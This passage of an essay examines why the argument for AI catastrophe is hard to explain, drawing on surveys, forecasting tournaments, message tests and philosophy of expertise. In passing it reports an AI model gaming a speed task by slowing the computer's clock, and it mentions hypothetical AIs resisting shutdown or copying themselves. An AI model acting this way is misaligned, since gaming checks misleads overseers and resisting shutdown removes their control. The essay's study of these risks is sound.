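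The third is wording that no ordinary person would use. In the version of the list that AI Impacts posted on another forum, one caption begins, "An orangutan uses a stick to control juice". It then says that humans use tools, structures and coordination to control the orangutan, and asks whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The post's author thought the caption sounded as if aliens had written it, and saw no reason to mention the stick. The replacement says that chimpanzees are stronger and more agile than people, but that people are more intelligent and can destroy chimpanzees' habitats or put them in zoos. It then asks whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

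This is much more natural. But one commenter preferred the original question because its mention of inventing humans makes readers think of people now inventing something more powerful than themselves. The rewrite removes that parallel along with the stick. Another commenter thought readers might object that orangutans can't invent anything of the kind. Both reactions are plausible, and the only way to learn which is more common is to ask some readers.

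The author imagines the reader summarizing the explanation afterwards and asks what that summary would have to contain. *Exposition as science*, an essay about explaining mathematics, proposes a similar but more systematic approach. It suggests that many explanations fail because the writer has no detailed model of the reader, including how much the reader can hold in mind and which misunderstanding is closest to the truth.

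Textbooks tend to illustrate a concept with obvious examples. The essay also recommends surprising examples, obvious non-examples and surprising non-examples, which would be easy to provide for AI risk. For misalignment, an obvious example is a robot that fights its makers to avoid shutdown, and a surprising one is a chatbot that guesses because training rewarded guessing. An obvious non-example is a working calculator. A surprising non-example is a chatbot that gets a sum wrong because it is still bad at arithmetic, since it isn't aiming at anything its developers didn't intend. The reader who asked why a software bug isn't misalignment probably needed a case like the last one.

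### Faults that an author can see and still keep

Linchuan Zhang's *The simple case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026) began as an attempt to fix problems in existing introductions to AI risk. Zhang, who posts as Linch, thought they tended to overcomplicate the argument with unnecessary details, overly complex analogies, or answers to disputes among insiders. A long reply to an objection is of little use to a newcomer who has never heard the objection. Zhang also noticed that many introductions include comparisons with other people's arguments, sound like science fiction when they no longer need to, and use jargon from machine learning or from the small community that discusses AI risk.

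Other people have made similar complaints. A commenter on *The simplest case for AI catastrophe* (2026), another posting of Zhang's article, was planning to refute the case for doom and was glad to see the article because cogent arguments for that case had been hard to find. A commenter on *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, a post about a public debate on AI risk, shared the concern about AI but was frustrated that the speakers who argued for it gave no clear, concrete account of how a catastrophe would happen. The commenter wrote that after years of research, the explanation still amounted to an exponential curve, panic and a boom.

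Zhang's article avoided only some of the faults on the list. Zhang admitted to leaving in surplus details, partly from habit and partly because the article wasn't entertaining enough without them. It still contained some replies to insiders and, although it had less jargon than many introductions, was "far from no jargon". Zhang thought such an essay should ideally deal with common objections so subtly that readers wouldn't notice, but lacked the skill to do this for all of them. The article was about 2,500 words long, though the target had been 1,000 to 1,200.

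A supporter of the first view could cite this as evidence that the subject doesn't fit into 1,200 words. But Zhang thought a more disciplined rewrite could be more compact, which suggests that at least some of the excess could be cut. The details that made the article entertaining are harder to classify. They may add nothing to the argument, but if they keep people reading until step four, cutting them could increase the loss.

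### Why experts misjudge their own explanations

People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this the "curse of knowledge" in 1989, as Academy 4SC's *Curse of Knowledge* recounts. A year later, in the most famous demonstration, Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. According to Temple Law's *Brain Lessons*, listeners identified 3 of the 120 songs, or 2.5%. The tappers had predicted 50%. They could hear the tune in their heads as they tapped, and did not realize how little of it reached the listener.

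Much the same thing happens in writing. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) reports five experiments in which people tended to overestimate how well they could communicate by e-mail. Two of the experiments suggest that this happens because people find it hard to get outside their own perspective. The bias may be weaker in some tasks, since in other experiments young adults kept track of someone else's false belief as well as their own beliefs.

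If experts on AI risk suffer from this curse, they are poor judges of whether the subject can be simplified. They can tell when a listener hasn't understood, but because their explanation seems clear to them, they blame the listener or the subject.

However, Newton's result doesn't show that a better explanation was available. Taps convey rhythm but no melody, so even a more skillful tapper probably couldn't have prevented most of the loss in her experiment. The tappers' mistake was to think the task was easy. The curse of knowledge is therefore also a reason to doubt an expert who says that anyone could understand AI risk in five minutes.

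The blogger drossbucket describes a related problem, which is that once an idea finally makes sense, it starts to feel obvious or boring and becomes unpleasant to write down. A commenter had recommended a popular website that explains mathematical intuition, and drossbucket noted that its creator began it as a student, while still figuring the ideas out. So the best time to explain something may be just after learning it, which is hard to reconcile with Olah and Carter's view that distillation needs deep understanding. The ideal explainer would have expert knowledge and a fresh memory of being confused, and few people have both for long. A more practical remedy is to show a draft to people who don't know the subject and ask what they think it means. The LessWrong post describes a test of this kind, in which the writer showed the chess poster to a partner.

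### Eight hundred short arguments

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tried paying for better exposition. Its AI Safety Arguments Competition offered $20,000 for paragraphs and for lines of up to 25 words that made the case for AI safety to policymakers, technology executives or machine-learning researchers. One entry compared people who assume that advanced AI would preserve humanity to an ant colony that trusts property developers to preserve its nest. Another asked how willing the reader would be to take a random pill from a pile of 100 if five were poisonous.

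The follow-up announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *$20k in bounties for AI safety public materials*, reports more than 800 submissions. With the help of 29 volunteers, the organizers chose about a tenth of them, checked their facts, divided the prize money among them and put them in a public spreadsheet. Each winning entry received about $250 on average.

The response suggests that people will produce explanations when someone rewards them. Many entries came from existing work, though, so some of the money went to collecting old explanations. The organizers had planned to test arguments on each audience afterwards. When a reader of the announcement asked for a ranking, the organizers replied that they didn't have enough data to rank the winners accurately, and that the best argument depends on the audience and the point being made. Their answer is sensible, but it leaves the form of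 research debt called noise, because a lawmaker's adviser has about 80 arguments and little idea which to use.

The format also limited the winners, because a line of 25 words can make somebody curious but has little room for four steps and a reason for each. The ant comparison conveys that an AI could destroy people without hating them, and the pill question conveys that a small risk of disaster is worth reducing. Each makes its point well, but neither explains why developers would fail to give an AI the right goals.

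The organizers evidently wanted longer explanations too. Their next bounty offered up to ten prizes of $2,000 for work accessible to someone who had never read a book or technical paper on AI safety. They expected most winning entries to take less than 30 minutes to read, watch or hear, which is about long enough for the whole argument.

### Ten people out of a hundred

The LessWrong post acknowledges that its three rewrites had not been rigorously tested on readers. It is less confident in them than in its criticisms, which makes sense, because it is easier to see that a sentence is confusing than to be sure that another one isn't.

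A commenter who works as a drama teacher and trivia host thought of about 100 people they saw regularly. The commenter guessed that 10 of them would understand the examples with 20 seconds of attention, and that the other 90 would learn nothing.

The author agreed that the explanations needed improvement and was willing to believe the figure of 10%, but expected those people to have more influence on the future than most. The author thought reaching 90% would be extremely ambitious, because it would be surprising if any logical argument could reliably *convince* that many people. This doesn't quite answer the commenter, who had asked how many people would understand, since a person can understand an argument and still reject it.

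An adult who reads 240 words a minute gets through 80 words in the 20 seconds, so most of the commenter's acquaintances would not finish the 103-word rewrite. The guess of 10 in 100 therefore depends as much on how little attention people give a text as on its wording. If they gave it two minutes, the number might be much higher, or it might hardly change.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could cut the rewrite to 78 words, give it to one group of lay readers and the original to another, allow both plenty of time, and ask each reader to explain why an AI might behave in ways its developers did not want. If readers of the rewrite did much better, that would directly support the view that poor exposition is to blame. If both groups did badly, that would count against this rewrite, though someone might still write a better one.

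Olah and Carter also observe that when people can't explain an idea well, this is often a sign that they don't understand it as well as they could. If that is true of AI risk, it would limit what any rewrite could achieve. An editor who replaces "outputs" with a plainer word still can't supply the reason for a step if nobody has worked that reason out.

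## The view that the argument is hard to explain because it is unfinished

People who hold this view think that some of those reasons are missing. When an argument is long but complete, D(L) is high for a leaflet and falls to zero once the writer has enough words. When a step has no good reason behind it, D(L) stays above zero at every length for a reader who wants to answer objections, because the writer can't include an answer that nobody has. The writer can still describe the gap accurately, so a reader who only wants to know how the debate stands need not lose anything.

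### A sentence or two

Logan Zoellner makes this complaint bluntly in the LessWrong post *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*. The bad arguments are long lists of claims, mostly without evidence, and Zoellner's main example is the list Yudkowsky published in 2022. Zoellner thinks some of its assumptions conflict with reality, including a fast takeoff, a rapid jump in AI ability from below human level to far above it. The weak arguments are that AI could doom everyone because it will be powerful and powerful systems can do unpredictable things.

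Zoellner ignores the bad arguments and counts all the weak ones together as one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds. Starting from a prediction market's 13%, Zoellner arrives at 30%, though doubling the odds gives 23%. Zoellner's own estimate is between 2% and 20%. The post calls this very low, but several commenters thought it high enough to justify a great deal of worry.

By Zoellner's standard, a strong argument fits in a sentence or two, and each claim in it is either self-evident or backed by evidence. The limit on length is there because every added step can fail. Five steps at 90% each, multiplied in the same way as the four steps earlier, give

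0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

Someone who is 90% sure of each step in a five-step argument, given the steps before it, should be only about 59% sure of the conclusion. With ten steps, the figure falls to about 35%. To be 90% sure of a five-step conclusion, a person has to be about 98% sure of each step.

Zoellner's example of a strong argument is about nuclear power. Experts agree that it costs more than solar power, but Zoellner thinks this is because regulators require reactors to be as safe as possible. Someone who disagrees at least knows what to ask, such as how much of the cost comes from regulation and whether any country has built reactors more cheaply.

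The multiplication is correct, but it applies to uncertain steps, not to sentences. One commenter replied that the length of an argument depends largely on shared premises, as in the election forecast example, and that many details in a long argument only clarify which argument the speaker means. For instance, a writer may describe an AI releasing a virus to show that killing people is possible, and the conclusion can still be true even if that method wouldn't work.

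Another commenter, who partly sided with Zoellner, distinguished the argument as someone states it from an ideal version that contains every necessary premise and nothing else. Only the ideal version determines how likely the conclusion is, so leaving out a premise makes an argument shorter but no more probable. The two commenters then provided an example when the first argued briefly that AI will not have values friendly to humans, because nobody knows how to give it any particular values and the people building it mostly don't think this needs solving. The second objected that this skipped almost all of the real argument, including the claim that AIs will act on values at all.

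### Several routes to the same place

Each extra step that a conclusion depends on makes it less likely, but having several routes that could each lead to it raises its probability. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish two pathways to extinction, one through misuse or accidents, such as a deadly pathogen made with AI's help, and one through an AI whose goals conflict with human interests. A reader who rejects step two of the usual argument can still worry about misuse and accidents.

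Suppose, for illustration, that there are five independent routes to catastrophe and humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding each. The same multiplication that earlier made catastrophe look doubtful again gives 59%, but here that is the chance of avoiding all five routes, which leaves a 41% chance of catastrophe.

Real routes are unlikely to be independent, since a competent government would probably reduce several of these dangers at once. Extra routes may make the conclusion more likely, but they don't repair the four-step argument. A listener who asked why an AI would seek power still has no answer.

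A third commenter on Zoellner's post agreed that the arguments for doom were incomplete or bad, but thought the arguments for survival were equally so. The commenter compared the debate to asking whether people could survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour before anyone had invented the engine. The answer depends on the boat's design and its driver. Because nothing like superhuman AI has existed, the commenter starts from a probability of about 50%, while Zoellner starts from the consensus of forecasters. Swoboda and colleagues found that the case against AI risk is common in the media but that scholars have rarely developed it rigorously.

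An unfinished argument for AI risk doesn't show that AI is safe. But it is awkward to explain, because some of the details that would convince a listener concern machines that don't exist yet.

### What "goal-directed" has to mean

Grace compiled the 2022 list of holes while preparing pages on the subject for AI Impacts, and says that they may be fillable and that other writers may already have filled them. The hole about the term "goal-directed" is particularly instructive because it looks like a problem of wording.

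Step two of the usual argument, that advanced AI will pursue goals, has support besides the commercial incentive already described. Training may produce systems that pursue goals even when nobody intends it. Also, according to "coherence arguments", a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent.

Step four is the claim that an AI with the wrong goals would take control. Grace points out that this follows readily for a utility maximizer, a system that gives every outcome a score and always does whatever it expects to score highest. Such a system usually has a reason to take control of nearly everything, because nearly everything could help or hinder it. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy with red cubes, but they become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

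A system can tend to bring about an outcome without behaving like this. An ordinary thermostat does so in a small way, and a cleverer one might also open and close the windows. A system at the far end of Grace's spectrum keeps a room at 68 degrees by renovating the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Grace calls everything short of a true maximizer a pseudo-agent, including people, since perfect maximization would take an impossible amount of computation. Near the mild end, Grace imagines a machine that tidies a house by following an enormous number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could do the job reliably without ever looking for a new way to do it, let alone seeking power.

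Steps two and four both sound right when they use a vague word like "goal", but a writer who wants to make step two clearer has to choose a meaning. "Companies will build AI that tends to produce the results they pay for" is easy to understand and believe, but step four doesn't follow from it. "Companies will build AI that takes every effective opportunity to produce some result" supports step four much better, but the reader can then ask why any company would build that, and the usual reasons for step two don't obviously answer this question. Clearer wording exposes this gap without filling it, so it could leave some readers less convinced.

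To fill the gap, the argument would have to show that the pressures on developers and on AI systems push those systems far enough along the spectrum to be dangerous. Grace doubts that they clearly do. If a maximizer with slightly wrong goals could destroy the world, a weaker one would presumably cause its owner smaller unpleasant surprises, which is a reason to buy something milder. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

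Coherence arguments have a different problem, which is that an AI can fix an inconsistency in its preferences and still be incoherent. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. These preferences are circular, and the AI tries to fix them by valuing oranges and pears equally. It now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that failed repairs like this are rarer than successful ones but doesn't know, and explaining the argument more clearly wouldn't settle the question.

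Some vague words are much easier to deal with. Swoboda and colleagues complain that people on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. A writer can solve that by picking one term and defining it.

Other gaps on the list concern quantities that nobody has measured. An AI's values don't have to match human values exactly, because people's own values differ, so step three depends on how close the match must be. Some writers argue that leaving out a single value, such as the dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. Grace replies that a human face also looks wrong without a nose, yet AI systems trained on photographs almost never produce faces without one.

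Grace also questions how much power intelligence brings. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean, because people get most of their power from shared knowledge and cooperation. An AI somewhat smarter than a person might therefore achieve less than expected. Grace concedes that AIs may also be better than people at using shared knowledge and cooperating, in which case this objection would matter little. A lay reader could follow each of these objections in a few sentences, but answering them would take evidence.

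### Experts who don't know the argument

An expert who rejects the argument may have found one of these holes or may never have met the argument at all. Field's survey of 111 experts suggests that the second case is common. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. (The abstract describes this as the share who had heard of it, but the survey's results show that more people had.)

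Their beliefs formed two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own tended to think that anyone could switch off a misbehaving AI and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who expected AIs to develop drives toward self-preservation tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent", and they differ on much the same question as Grace's gap. But the two groups overlap. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

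Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the other experts. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23. The square of that is about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief.

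The survey also included a small experiment in which participants rated nine statements, read one of four passages, and rated the statements again. The passages were an explanation of alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose a little, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and they spent less than five minutes on it. An experiment this small could have detected only a large effect, and five minutes is far too short to present the whole argument.

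The survey is therefore better evidence that the argument has been poorly communicated than that it is unfinished. People can't reject an argument for its gaps if nobody has explained it to them. A different project came closer to finding out what they would think after a thorough explanation.

### Eight weeks of disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

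The project lasted eight weeks. The sceptics read introductory material on AI risk and could question experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for "cruxes", events that would change their minds. Between calls they argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on all this and the median concerned participant 31. These are the groups' median forecasts:

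| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

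Argument had little to do with even the small movement toward agreement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap either. At the end, the participants listed the best arguments on each side, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could describe the other's case well. One concerned participant summed up the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would all have to go wrong, and the concerned side's case as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". The two groups disagreed about which outcome needs the long chain of steps, as in the two calculations that both gave 59%.

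This result has limitations. The organizers chose 22 people because they disagreed, and the sceptics came from a 2022 tournament in which discussion had already failed to bring the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be able to summarize an argument without fully understanding it. Their definition of existential catastrophe was also narrow, requiring either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. An AI that took permanent control but left billions of people alive wouldn't count.

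Still, 80 hours is about 190 times as long as the 26-minute conversation estimated earlier. If better explanation could remove most of the disagreement, 80 hours should have removed some of it. The groups differed in what they took for granted. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals. People who see the same gap in an argument can therefore still disagree about what to assume until someone fills it.

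*Why They Disagree* (2025) reports a similar pattern in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, where optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about causes and predictions rather than moral values. This is somewhat encouraging because evidence can settle a prediction, though it may come slowly. One of the best cruxes Rosenberg and colleagues identified was whether the evaluation group METR or a similar organization would find, by 2030, that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5.

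### What AI systems have shown since

Some premises have become much less speculative. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Across this and three other benchmarks, superforecasters gave the progress AI actually made an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters, who were the more sceptical group, were more wrong about how fast AI would improve. But accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so it gives little help in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

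Forecasts have changed as events unfolded. *Introducing LEAP* describes the institute's current three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Respondents predict how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, roughly halving the gap between them.

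By June 2026, superforecasters thought it slightly more likely than experts did that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives median forecasts of 70% for superforecasters and 62% for experts. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The institute's summary gives no superforecaster figure for that question, so it doesn't show whether the old disagreement about extinction has shrunk.

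Evidence about goals has also accumulated. In 2022, Grace thought one harmless future might be dominated by systems like the text generator GPT, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. But in May 2026, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate. A system that can do this steers toward a result over many steps, so step two is no longer speculative in the weak sense of "goal". When asked to speed up a program, OpenAI's o3 slowed the computer's clock, the kind of strange route that Grace's rule-following house cleaner would never look for.

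Neither case shows an AI that would take every opportunity, over years and in unfamiliar situations, to get what it wants. The systems have moved along Grace's spectrum, but nobody knows how far along it the danger begins. An explainer can now support the first half of the argument with real events, which take fewer words to explain than theory and require less trust from the listener. The explanation of why such a system would go on to seize control is still mostly theoretical, and the sceptics in the 2023 project had already heard it at length.

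## The view that attention and trust matter more than understanding

The sceptics in that project spent a median of 80 hours on AI risk, but most people will never spend even one hour on it. Only 16% of the American public say they follow even science news very closely, according to the National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017). People who hold the fourth view think explainers worry too much about what readers would learn from a text and too little about whether anyone will read it or believe its writer.

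Some invented figures show how this could matter more than clarity. Suppose 5% of an audience reads a text, 40% of those readers understand it, and half of the people who understand it trust the writer enough to accept the conclusion. Then

0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01,

so one person in a hundred accepts it. A perfectly clear text would raise this to 2.5 in a hundred, while getting half the audience to read the original text would raise it to ten. The second figure is probably too generous, because reluctant readers are likely to understand less than willing ones. Still, no improvement in clarity can help people who never start reading.

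### Better informed and further apart

The deficit model of science communication is the idea that people disagree with scientists because they lack information. If so, people who know more science should view it more favorably and make decisions that fit the evidence better. The National Academies found that the link between knowledge and these outcomes is weak, absent or negative once researchers account for factors such as values and background. People also form opinions without much knowledge. Most Americans want labels on genetically modified food, for example, but far fewer know much about it.

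The best-known test comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*. They asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. The participants also took a science quiz, with questions such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and solved 14 mathematical problems. In one of these, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. (The ball costs five cents, though ten is the tempting answer.)

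People with higher scores were very slightly less worried, whereas the deficit model implies they should have been more worried. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, and even the larger accounts for less than 1% of the variation in concern.

Values made a much bigger difference. People who favored social hierarchy and disliked collective interference rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while people with egalitarian and communal values rated it at 7.4. Higher scorers were slightly more concerned in the egalitarian group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less concerned in the hierarchical group (−0.12), so the gap was widest among people who knew the most and reasoned best. The gap over nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

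Kahan and colleagues suggest that this is reasonable for an individual. A refinery worker in Oklahoma City can't change the climate by worrying about it, but may lose friends at work by doing so. Someone good at reasoning is also good at finding reasons to agree with those friends. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015), Kahan adds that people from opposed groups largely agree on what climate science has found. If so, a person can know what scientists think and still not accept it, and a clearer explanation wouldn't help.

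This is weaker evidence against explaining AI risk than it first appears, because the quiz tested general science, not understanding of why carbon dioxide warms the planet. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* describes an analysis of surveys from 119 countries in which understanding that humans cause climate change was the strongest predictor of seeing it as a risk. A survey can't easily separate understanding that claim from accepting it, but the result suggests that relevant knowledge matters more than general science knowledge.

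Climate change may also be an unusual case. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked two American samples about 17 statements on controversial scientific topics. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers to most of them, and basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of agreement with scientists. Kahan's pattern may therefore apply mainly to the few topics that have come to signal political identity. If AI risk became one of them, better explanations would probably persuade fewer people than they would now.

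### Extinction against jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should not lead with extinction. One of the three psychological barriers it proposes is that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message.

People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but someone who expects the first year's increase to repeat each year would predict only elevenfold growth. A scenario in which AI improves this fast therefore feels unrealistic.

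The third is that people engage most easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films have depicted one, but they also make it look like fiction.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these mechanisms in the case of AI risk. The first mechanism also fits some of their own examples badly. Online searches for AI-related suicide rose sharply in August 2025 after news of a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation", previously near zero, rose too. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with mobilizing the public. Both stories were about death, yet people paid attention to them. The third mechanism explains this better, because a parent can easily imagine losing a child, and many viewers in 1983 remembered bombed cities.

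In October 2025, they tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. They wanted to find the messages most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition.

Messages about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also did well, with little variation among them. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Most demographic groups ranked existential risk last or second to last, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. Opinion doesn't seem to be split the way it is over climate change, where one group is alarmed and another isn't.

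A forced choice measures only relative appeal, so a theme can come last even if all six move people. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could write on a theme. A single line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality lowered the mental health average. Without it, that theme scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. The winning theme also doesn't guarantee action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

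Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, came closer to measuring the effect of a message on its own. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 American and British participants. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts, about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

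The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 points out of ten in the second experiment, but showed no such drop in the larger third one. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

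The two studies are compatible, because a message about extinction can raise concern and still do worse than a message about jobs. Five headlines are too short to give the four steps and a reason for each, so the participants' concern rose without anyone explaining the argument to them.

Polls also reveal little about understanding, however much concern they report, because a person who has worked through all four steps and one who remembers *The Terminator* can both say they are concerned. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. But people asked to rank the world's problems put AI below war, climate change and unemployment. These figures are from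 2025, and the jump in searches that August shows how quickly public attention can change.

### Sounding ashamed

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) gives nearly the opposite advice. Soares thinks the central concern is simple, sensible and widely supported, but that when speakers sound ashamed of it, listeners treat it as shameful. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest remark was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a much bigger worry and could start within three years.

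Soares makes the same complaint about SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares's who had helped draft the bill thought it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought it was too timid, and that politicians took it for ordinary regulation because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. Soares admits that both could read the veto as support for what they already believed.

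Soares considers the praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before publication to be better evidence. Of seven national security professionals approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment, and celebrities rarely answered cold emails. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows how the same readers would have received a more cautious book.

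One commenter agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed but thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so. The listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are an idiot, and no longer feels free to ask why. The commenter tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the idea that an AI might want to take people's stuff. Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. His point was that people in the field often answer a simple question by hesitantly discussing whether the chance of doom is 90% or "only" 25%.

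Another commenter warned that blunt talk can sound like Pascal's mugging, an argument that a tiny chance of an enormous disaster should outweigh everything else. People hear such arguments regularly and learn to ignore them. Soares blamed this on a lack of candor, since speakers who think the danger is large often fall back on saying that even a very small chance would matter.

Soares and Trippenbach et al. could each be right about their own audiences. Officials and security professionals think about disasters for a living and had a whole book to consider, while the survey participants compared short messages, four at a time. A better test of Soares's advice would be to present the same content to similar listeners, confidently to some and apologetically to others.

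### Taking an expert's word for it

Soares also recommends asking a dismissive person what they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI labs and the most cited researchers don't. This reply skips the four steps and relies on trust. The philosopher John Hardwig gives a reason to think that relying on trust can be legitimate.

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson without evidence for a claim can still have good reason to believe it, if they have good reason to think that an expert does. This holds even if the layperson couldn't understand the expert's evidence. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. No author could have done all this alone, and many wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a particular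 number.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Exceptions include cases where an expert is lying or has an interest in the outcome. When experts disagree, a layperson has to suspend judgment or admit that their belief has no rational basis.

Experts on AI do disagree, even about which dangers deserve the most concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of them picked. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%.

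Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful about choosing between rival experts. A juror who didn't see a crime can still find out which of two eyewitnesses was there and whether each has good eyesight. Goldman proposes five kinds of evidence that a novice might use similarly to judge experts. Levy (2024) lists and criticizes them in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. All five are hard to apply to AI risk.

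| What the novice checks | The difficulty with AI risk |
|---|---|
| Who answers objections better | A practiced debater can sound convincing on either side |
| How many other experts agree | Many signed the statement on extinction, but others dissent |
| What qualified judges think of each expert | Hinton and LeCun shared computing's highest honor, the Turing Award |
| Interests and biases | People on both sides have worked for companies that sell AI |
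| Track record | Forecasting accuracy so far has almost no correlation with views on long-term risk |

Levy argues that using such tests reliably takes the expertise the novice lacks. For example, agreement among experts is stronger evidence if they formed their views independently. But scientists rightly rely on one another, and an outsider can't easily tell when they do so too much. According to Levy, people can use the tests to extend trust they already have to new sources, but not to decide whom to trust when they are at a loss. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies to Goldman that the principle behind the worry about independence is not true in general, so counting experts may be more useful than Goldman allows.

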